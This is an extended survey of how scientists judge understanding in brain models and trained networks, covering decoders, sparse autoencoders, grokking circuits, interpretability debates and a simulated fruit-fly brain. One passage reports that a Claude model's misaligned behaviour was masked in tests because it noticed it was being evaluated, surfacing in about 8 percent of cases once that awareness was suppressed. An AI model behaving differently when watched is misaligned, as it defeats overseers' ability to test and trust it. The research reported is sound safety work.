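These theories became practical when neuroscientists started to use trained networks as models of the brain. A network trained to recognise objects can predict how neurons in the visual system will respond to new images, often much better than older models can. Thompson reports that supporters of this work regularly face the charge of "replacing one black box with another". For example, a network trained to classify natural sounds predicted activity in the auditory brain better than the best hand-designed model. But nobody had chosen what the network's units should represent, so a critic could say that the network now needed explaining as well as the brain.

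Chirimuuta argues that in this field, better predictions have come with a loss of understanding. The argument draws on decoders, programs that estimate a person's or animal's intended movement from the activity of the motor cortex, for example to steer a robotic arm. A method from 1986, the population vector algorithm, assumes each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and that its firing rate changes with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. It multiplies each preferred direction by how far the neuron's firing rate is above or below its average, then adds up the results.

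Suppose four neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the intended direction is 30°. The horizontal parts add up to 1.73 and the vertical parts to 1, which gives exactly 30°. The method also assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread. If we add a second neuron that prefers 0°, the horizontal total rises to 2.60 and the answer drops to about 21°. We could have foreseen an error toward 0° without calculating, so the model meets de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

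Researchers now think that both assumptions are false. The decoder still worked surprisingly well, partly because the brain compensates for the bias when someone uses the device in real time. Chirimuuta argues that newer decoders built from artificial networks predict much more accurately, but nobody can reason about them in this way. She concludes that accuracy and understanding trade off against each other, and that this trade-off fits views like Elgin's better than views on which understanding consists of true explanations.

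The examples show that prediction and understanding can occur separately, but Hodgkin and Huxley's equations gave both. A patient who wants to move a robotic arm has good reason to prefer the better predictor. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that opacity interferes with only a narrow set of scientific goals, and notes that Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, two pioneers of machine learning, put prediction ahead of explanation.

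Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend the networks as explanations. They accept Kaplan and Craver's demand for a mapping, but think the mapping can be quite abstract. For them, a model has to be detailed enough to run, taking in an image and producing the behaviour. It also has to correspond to a brain as one animal's brain corresponds to another's. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so researchers already compare them by looking for populations of neurons that do equivalent work. Cao and Yamins apply the same standard to a network. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, describe this as treating the network as a "runnable abstraction".

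By this standard, a neuron-by-neuron replica is far more exact than necessary, since it reproduces many individual differences that don't matter to vision. Experiments can also show that a claimed mapping is wrong. Many researchers match the successive layers of a network to successive areas of the visual system. Colaço and colleagues describe a study by Sexton and Love, who fed recorded brain activity into a network to see whether it could still categorise images. Even with activity from early visual areas, the network could do so only when the activity was fed into a late layer, which counts against matching the layers to the areas one by one.

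Emily Sullivan argues that our understanding is limited mainly by "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. She defines link uncertainty as a "lack of scientific and empirical evidence supporting the link" between a model and its target (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). For example, doctors have independent evidence that the look of a mole is connected to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can help us understand the disease even if we can't follow its calculations. A network meant to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces has no such support, and explaining its weights wouldn't provide any. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also cites Meskhidze, who argues that cosmologists have gained understanding from machine learning by using it alongside conventional simulations.

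Sullivan is right that an opaque model can help us understand something else. But a perfect replica has almost no link uncertainty, and a copied network file has none when the network itself is what we want to understand. People who have the file still can't say how the network works. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about training, which remains opaque even to researchers who have full access to how it works. Good evidence for the link is therefore necessary for understanding, but not sufficient.

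### When the one who understands is a machine

So far the question has been whether people understand a system with the help of a model. Freeborn asks whether a learning system can itself understand its target. On this proposal, a system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
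3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. For a network, these include the fixed steps that turn the world into input numbers and the output numbers into predictions.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

To rule out memorising, Freeborn uses a test based on compression. If H is the system's hypothesis and D is the data, then

```
L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)
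```

where L is the length of the shortest description. The hypothesis, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, has to be shorter than a plain list of the data. The hypothesis must also capture something lasting about the target, so the system's predictions should stay correct when irrelevant features change.

Freeborn's clearest example is a network that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and Freeborn trained the network on 60 percent of them. At first it got those pairs right and most of the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it got nearly all the pairs right.

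Freeborn distinguishes structural from reductive understanding. A system has structural understanding if relations within its model match the relevant relations in the target. To understand a property reductively, the system must be able to derive it from a higher-level model that follows from the target's more basic workings. Reductive understanding is therefore closer to reduction to principles than to reduction to parts.

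To illustrate the difference, Freeborn trained two systems on some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky on each date. It picked up real patterns, including the periods when Mars appears to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. The other fitted an elliptical orbit to the positions. This gave a period of 687.05 days, compared with a modern figure of about 687, and an eccentricity (a measure of how far the ellipse is from a circle) of 0.096, compared with 0.093. Freeborn thinks this may be a limited case of reductive understanding, though much of the credit belongs to whoever built the ellipse into the system.

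Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have real structural understanding, but that it is usually "fractured". They tend to learn a patchwork of rules that each work in some region, because training favors whatever reduces the error and puts little pressure on a network to replace a good patchwork with one general rule. The remainder network did learn a general rule, partly because training penalized large weights and because a simple rule existed.

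Freeborn doesn't discuss replicas, but we can apply the conditions to one. An idle replica predicts nothing, so it fails. If we add equipment that puts the replica in the same state as the original, runs it and reports the result, the combined system has a model, bridge principles and a way to derive predictions. It also isn't a memorised table of everything the original does, because a wiring list can be far shorter than such a table, as it is for a 32-bit adder.

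So the replica and its equipment would have structural understanding of what the original does, but not reductive understanding, because they contain no higher-level model. The understanding would belong to the apparatus, so its owner might have none. Few critics of replicas would be persuaded by this, because the account also implies that a copied adder with a keypad and a screen understands adders. Freeborn calls the account deliberately "thin" and suggests that a requirement to represent causes would make it richer, but a replica would probably meet that requirement too.

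### If running the replica answers every question

The best case for counting reproduction as understanding starts from a standard that most of these philosophers accept in some form, the ability to answer "what if" questions. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) recommends such questions as a test of understanding. Someone with a replica of the system could pass this test by running the replica for every question. If all the answers are correct, it is unclear what understanding this person lacks.

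One could reply that the person and the replica together understand the brain. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a huge rule book, without knowing any Chinese, and some philosophers reply that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Freeborn's account allows for this, because the "agent" can be a whole system. But the person who has to leave the room and consult the replica for each answer would still lack something.

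One advantage of knowing the principle is speed, because someone who knows it can answer without waiting for a replica to run. A faster computer would shorten the wait, but no physical machine could try every combination of changes, and, as with Rule 30, no number of runs can show that something will never happen. A non-human intelligence would face the same limits.

The replica also lets its owner answer questions about only one brain, and the owner may want to know what all brains that recognise faces have in common. The owner could build variants and test them, as researchers did with the yeast networks, but someone has to decide which variants belong to that class. A machine could test far more variants than a person could, but it would still need a general argument to cover the ones it hadn't tested.

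The owner also has to know what to ask, since they get answers only to the questions they think of, and has to recognise what the answers have in common. Testing every pair of inputs on the 4-bit adder with the broken carry wire produces a list of 96 failures, but the owner still has to notice that a carry should have crossed the break in each one. The same break in a 32-bit adder causes about 7 × 10¹⁸ failures, so a machine with an excellent memory would also benefit from noticing the pattern, though it might be much better at this than we are.

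The demand that a human be able to grasp the answer is different. As Thompson notes, Lillicrap and Kording's demand for a compact description comes from the limits of human cognition. De Regt and Dieks's criterion depends on the abilities of whoever uses the theory, and *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* extends it to artificial scientists. A machine might immediately recognize what follows from a description of a million connections, which would make that description intelligible to it.

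Some machines might give equally good answers by running a very fast internal replica of the system. Such a machine would not count as understanding the system under De Regt and Dieks's criterion, because it does the full calculation every time, but it would under Freeborn's conditions. For any question the machine had time to simulate, we couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it was running a replica, so we would have to look at how it produced them.

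## 2020 onwards: taking trained networks apart

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's weights and activations to find the procedure that the particular network has learned, which learning mechanics does not try to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form partly to work that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2020. Olah's group described image networks as features connected into circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a wheel. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation. In one of their circuits, units that respond to windows and wheels send signals to a unit that responds to cars. Windows near the top of the image excite the car unit, as do wheels near the bottom.

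The AI company Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as finding a network's features and then working out how they interact. Researchers hope this will give a description of the network that is much shorter than a list of its weights.

### Superposition

Anthropic (2023) judged a network's most obvious parts, the units usually called neurons, to be a poor choice for analysis because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image network Inception v1, for example, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

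The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activations instead of its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activations are a point on a plane, and three features have directions 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives cos 120°, or −0.5, which the next layer can turn into zero. Three features therefore fit into two neurons as long as they are rarely active together, because when two are active at strength 1, each measures only 0.5.

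A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular, so the interference can be much smaller. But each neuron then takes part in many features, so we learn little by looking at one neuron alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

To recover the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations x from one place in the original network and has to reproduce it from a list of feature strengths f, most of which should be zero:

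```
f = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = Df + d
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)
```

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and d to make the loss small. The first part of the loss is the error in reproducing x, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Researchers limit the length of the columns of D, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns very long. A person or a language model then labels each feature from the inputs that activate it most.

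The penalty also shrinks the features it keeps. For a single feature with true strength a and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated sparse autoencoder, which achieves a better balance between accuracy and sparsity.

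A sparse autoencoder shortens the description of each activation, but not of the network. A few dozen features may be enough to describe what 4,000 neurons are doing at one moment. But if the autoencoder has 100,000 features in total, specifying their directions alone takes 400 million numbers.

It is also hard to know whether the network itself uses the features an autoencoder finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can thus reproduce activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

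### The replacement model

A list of features doesn't show how the network gets from one feature to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic addressed this by training sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, then using them to replace part of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with layers of ordinary neurons called MLP layers. The replacement model keeps the attention layers and uses the new features instead of the MLP neurons.

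For a given prompt, researchers can then draw an attribution graph, in which each node is an active feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. If a feature has strength 5 and its link to a later feature has weight 0.4, it contributes 2 to that sum. They then remove the nodes and arrows that hardly affect the answer.

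In the group's best-known example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California inside the original model, its output changed to "Sacramento", as they had predicted.

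But the replacement model is a poor copy. The largest one Anthropic built for an 18-layer test model chose the same next word as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. To make a graph match the original on a given prompt, researchers add "error nodes" containing whatever the features fail to reproduce, and nobody knows what these nodes mean. The graphs also don't explain why attention moved a piece of information from one word to another. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

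So researchers have partly replaced one opaque network with another. The replacement can have tens of millions of features, too many for anyone to read through, and it reproduces the original much less accurately than a copy of the file would. It is useful because its parts are labeled and because researchers can use a small part of it, for one prompt at a time, to design an experiment on the original. The Dallas experiment is good evidence about one chain of steps in the original model, even if the replacement is inaccurate elsewhere.

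### A network that adds on a circle

For one small network, researchers have found something much closer to a complete explanation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, a task Freeborn later used. Judging by its layout, the network has roughly 226,000 weights.

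The network trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs. Like Freeborn's, it memorised those pairs long before it got the rest right, which took about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The procedure it had learned resembles adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and adds the angles of the two inputs using formulas from school trigonometry:

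```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
```

For each possible answer c, it then computes

```
cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
```

It does this for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the results, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

The total has to be highest at the right answer. A cosine is never more than 1, and cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) equals 1 only if k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and doesn't divide k, it must divide a + b − c, so c is the correct remainder. All five cosines are then 1.

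One frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, and a small error could tip the balance. Using five separates the answers much better. For 60 + 70, the correct remainder is 17. If we give the five frequencies equal weight, the totals are:

| Answer | Total |
|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 5.00 |
| 18 | −1.97 |
| 1 or 33 (the closest rivals) | 2.59 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's outputs and its neurons. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million scores in all. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 percent of their variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula involving one frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas increased the network's error by 3 percent and did not reduce its accuracy.

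They also removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger, but removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 percent. The part of the network's output that the explanation omits was therefore making the output slightly worse.

The explanation also accounts for the sudden improvement. By tracking the five frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still failed on new pairs. Training also penalised large weights, and over the next few thousand passes this penalty removed what the network had memorised. The network's performance on new pairs jumped only then. However, Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

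This is a reduction to principles. A formula and five frequencies describe nearly everything the 226,000 weights do, and someone who knows them can predict the effect of removing a frequency. The methods tried on the microprocessor produced no comparable description. But the task was known to have a short rule, the network was tiny, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Clocks and pizzas

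Even here, researchers have disagreed about the intermediate steps. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks compute the same sum with an algorithm the team called the pizza, instead of Nanda's clock. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that the team also found networks that run several algorithms in parallel.

A pizza network places both numbers on a circle and adds the two points as vectors, instead of adding their angles. The sum points halfway between them, so its direction still depends on a + b, but its length depends on how far apart they are. If the points are nearly opposite each other, the sum is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. For some differences between a and b, the network therefore gets only a weak signal from one frequency and has to rely on its others.

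Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two are the same algorithm. They analysed one of Zhong's clock networks and found the same disc-shaped pattern in its neurons as in a pizza network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls the procedure in two-layer networks a majority vote among frequencies.

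A formula can fit a network's output well even when the network uses a different algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the output of an artificial pizza network, and that the pizza formula does equally well on an artificial clock network. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test a property on which they differ, such as whether the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b.

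All of these accounts keep the idea that a few waves reinforce each other at the right answer. They differ on how the network combines its inputs, which is a question at Marr's second level. If this is hard to settle for a network whose every weight is known and whose task can be stated in one line, it will be much harder for a language model.

### Can terabytes become a paragraph?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think that the whole approach is a mistake. Their case, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), includes this argument:

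1. An advanced model's abilities are stored in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte.
3. A description that much shorter can keep the general patterns, but it will lose the rare cases that no simple rule covers.
4. Risks often arise in rare cases.
5. So an explanation that people can grasp will probably omit what matters most for safety.

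A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so this would be an extreme compression. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. That is true of the network that adds on a circle, which one line of code could replace, but nobody knows a comparable line for writing English.

They also cite the field's past results. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components that a 70-billion-weight model seemed to use for one task, but the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, the sentences that activated one neuron appeared to share a theme, but the theme disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of sentences.

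Hendrycks and Hiscott want general rules but reject reduction to parts. They point out that meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and recommend looking for rules in a model's overall patterns of activity. One method they favour finds a direction across many neurons that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens it. This puts them close to Anderson, who also expected new principles at higher levels.

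Their argument about compression also counts against their own proposal. A high-level rule that fits in a paragraph will leave out rare cases, just as a short list of circuits will. They could reply that engineers can measure and change a model's honesty without fully explaining it. But then an incomplete account of circuits may also be good enough for some purposes.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, takes roughly this view. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations would be much more valuable than vague ones, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful.

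Google DeepMind's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this awareness and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 percent of cases. The researchers learned that the earlier result was misleading without needing to know how the rest of the model worked.

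One can also object to the second premise, because an explanation doesn't have to fit in anyone's head all at once if people can search it. Engineers can trace a fault in a large program by reading the few functions involved, without remembering every line. An explanation of a terabyte-sized model might fill many volumes, but a reader might need only one page to answer a given question.

That works only if the model is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, so that the page doesn't depend on all the others. It also helps more with explaining something harmful a model has already done than with guaranteeing that it will never do such a thing. Investigators can look up what was active during a past event, but a guarantee requires them to rule out every route, including ones nobody thought to search for. The argument about rare cases seems right for such guarantees.

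### Google DeepMind's retreat

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work well on new disguises, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

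They compared it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations, fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe too did worse on the new tricks, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could achieve similar results on tasks like this.

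Marks objects that the test did not really measure whether autoencoders find a network's concepts, because even with a perfect list of concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them might not beat one that uses everything. This objection is fair for the comparison with 20 features, but it doesn't explain why the reconstruction lost information.

Because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. The team's leader explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had also stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. It now picks a problem relevant to safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

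Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, from trying to understand models fully to research that should help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less by reading what the models write.

These two teams are among those that tried hardest to take networks apart completely, so their changes of plan are some evidence that the task is much harder than they had hoped. The changes don't show that a full account is impossible, since both teams want results soon and a project can be worth doing even if it takes longer.

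### Back to single neurons

Other researchers became more optimistic in 2026 because they began to think that neurons might be good parts after all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had earlier helped develop the study of circuits, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence.

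According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata concluded that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, made at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For language models, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

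*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

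In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

If neurons are the right parts, researchers can study the original network directly and may not need a replacement model with large errors. But they could know what each part does and still lack a short account of the whole. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, meaning only a small share of them matter at a time. In the one model where they measured this, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer made predictions 2.9 percent worse.

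inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each word or piece of a word. Explanations built from neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to understand.

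*Media Monitor* also reports two objections to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. The later studies make the claim about neurons more than a hunch, but Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is too, because someone can understand what individual neurons do without understanding what the network does with them.

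### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it could take too long. The network that adds on a circle has 512 neurons, which have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible subsets, so nobody could test them all.

There may be no fast general way to find the smallest circuit that matches a network on every possible input. McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so for any logical formula we can build a network that outputs 1 if its inputs satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. If no inputs satisfy the formula, the network always outputs 0, and the smallest matching circuit has no neurons. If some inputs do satisfy it, the circuit needs at least one neuron. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be satisfied. Nobody knows a fast general method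 for that problem, and most experts think none exists.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in this sense. Some remain intractable even if we limit features of the network or the circuit, or accept an approximate answer. They also identified less ambitious searches that are feasible.

These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to analyze. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations repeated at regular intervals and guessed, without searching through subsets, that the network was using waves.

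Researchers can also accept a circuit that may not be the smallest. They can try removing neurons one at a time, keep each removal that leaves the behaviour intact on a fixed set of examples, and stop when no more can be removed. For 512 neurons, this takes at most about 131,000 tests. Starting with a different neuron may lead to a different circuit. More than one set of neurons can therefore be a correct account of what carries out a behaviour, and passing the test doesn't show that a circuit is the only one.

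### What should count as an explanation?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The clock and pizza algorithms can both give the right sums, so we need explanatory faithfulness to tell which one a network uses.

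Faithfulness can't be the only standard for an explanation, because a copy of the network's file is perfectly faithful in both senses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to compress what the network does in a way that helps people understand it. They point out that a zip file is compressed but usually no easier to understand than the original. How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

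Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list steps at which researchers often conclude too much, many of them familiar from neuroscience:

- Finding structure in neurons, features or circuits doesn't show that this is the best level at which to explain the behaviour.
- Being able to read a piece of information from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it.
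- If removing a component changes the behaviour, we know that the component matters, but not what it does.
- Knowing what each component does still leaves open how the components depend on each other.
- An explanation should say what stays the same when the network is trained again or made larger.

The linear probe for harmful requests illustrates the second point. It detects harmful intent from the model's activations almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that the model represents harmful intent as a single concept or acts on it. The "Donkey Kong transistor" illustrates the third. The effect of removing a component from a language model can be even harder to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate.

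The analysis of the network that adds on a circle meets most of these standards. It describes what the neurons compute and how the outputs use the result. The same basic pattern also appeared in networks with other primes and different numbers of layers. The argument over clocks and pizzas is about the fourth and fifth points.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it learns to generalise. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism. If von Neumann's suggestion about the visual brain also holds for large image networks, the conjecture is false for those networks, however good the tools become.

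## 2024 onwards: does a model that behaves correctly contain the right mechanism?

Nobody can copy a brain as exactly as they can copy the file of a trained network. People who model brains build what they can, compare the model's behaviour with the animal's, and hope that a model that behaves correctly does so through the right mechanism. A similar distinction exists between simulation and emulation. A model may have behavioural fidelity, meaning that it does what the original does, but little biological fidelity, which is how closely its parts and their effects on one another match the original's.

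### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

The Blue Brain Project had to infer most of its model's wiring, but biologists have measured the wiring of the fruit fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the connectome of an adult fly's brain to simulate 127,400 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses.

The simulated neurons are all identical. Each has a voltage v that rests at −52 millivolts. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. Incoming spikes change a second quantity, g, which pulls on the voltage and fades within a few milliseconds:

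```
20 dv/dt = (−52 − v) + g
 5 dg/dt = −g
```

Time is in milliseconds. When another neuron fires, it adds 0.275 to g for each synapse it makes onto this one. If the other neuron is inhibitory, it subtracts 0.275 instead. (A separate program predicts from electron microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits.)

Solving these equations shows that a single spike raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts per synapse. The threshold is 7 millivolts away, so one spike can make the neuron fire only if the connection has at least 162 synapses. Smaller connections can do so only when many spikes arrive close together.

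The team took the other constants from earlier models and measurements, and fitted only the 0.275. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, who later reused the model, report in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) that the team chose this value so that the taste of sugar would activate a motor neuron called MN9. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, driving the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 was activated in only 1 run out of 100. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because the team had chosen the constant to suit it.

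The better evidence comes from predictions that played no part in choosing the constant. Shiu and colleagues took 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region and used light to switch on each type in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. The 10 hits out of 11 are stronger evidence, since 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that work.

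The model also made a correct prediction that would have been hard to make from the direct connections alone. Flies groom their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. In the model, the first group activated the grooming neuron strongly and the second hardly at all, and recordings from flies showed the same difference. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron, which may explain its weak effect. When the team silenced those three neurons in the model, the second group was able to activate the grooming neuron. This explanation had not yet been tested in flies.

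Altogether, experiments matched 91 percent of the 164 predictions the team could check. The figure is 84 percent without the 106 cell types in the feeding region, most of which have no effect on MN9.

Some of the model's mistakes are informative too. Switching on a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one changes nothing. In a living brain, Phantom may be silencing another inhibitory neuron that was suppressing the response. Another type, Usnea, seems to work partly through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the connectome doesn't record.

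The model leaves out the shapes of the neurons and nearly all of their chemistry, yet most of its tested predictions about two behaviours are correct. The pattern of connections and their signs therefore seem to be most of what matters for those behaviours. The model also makes the problem more manageable. Of the hundreds of neurons that respond to sugar, it identifies 47 that can activate MN9 on their own, and 14 of those whose removal noticeably weakens the response.

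### Giving the brain a body

Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. In March 2026 Eon released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. The brain is Shiu's model, extended to about 140,000 neurons, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program

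1. turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, so that touching sugar, for example, activates the sugar-sensing neurons;
2. calculates how the brain responds;
3. reads a few output neurons and translates their activity into commands such as "turn" or "go faster";
4. moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

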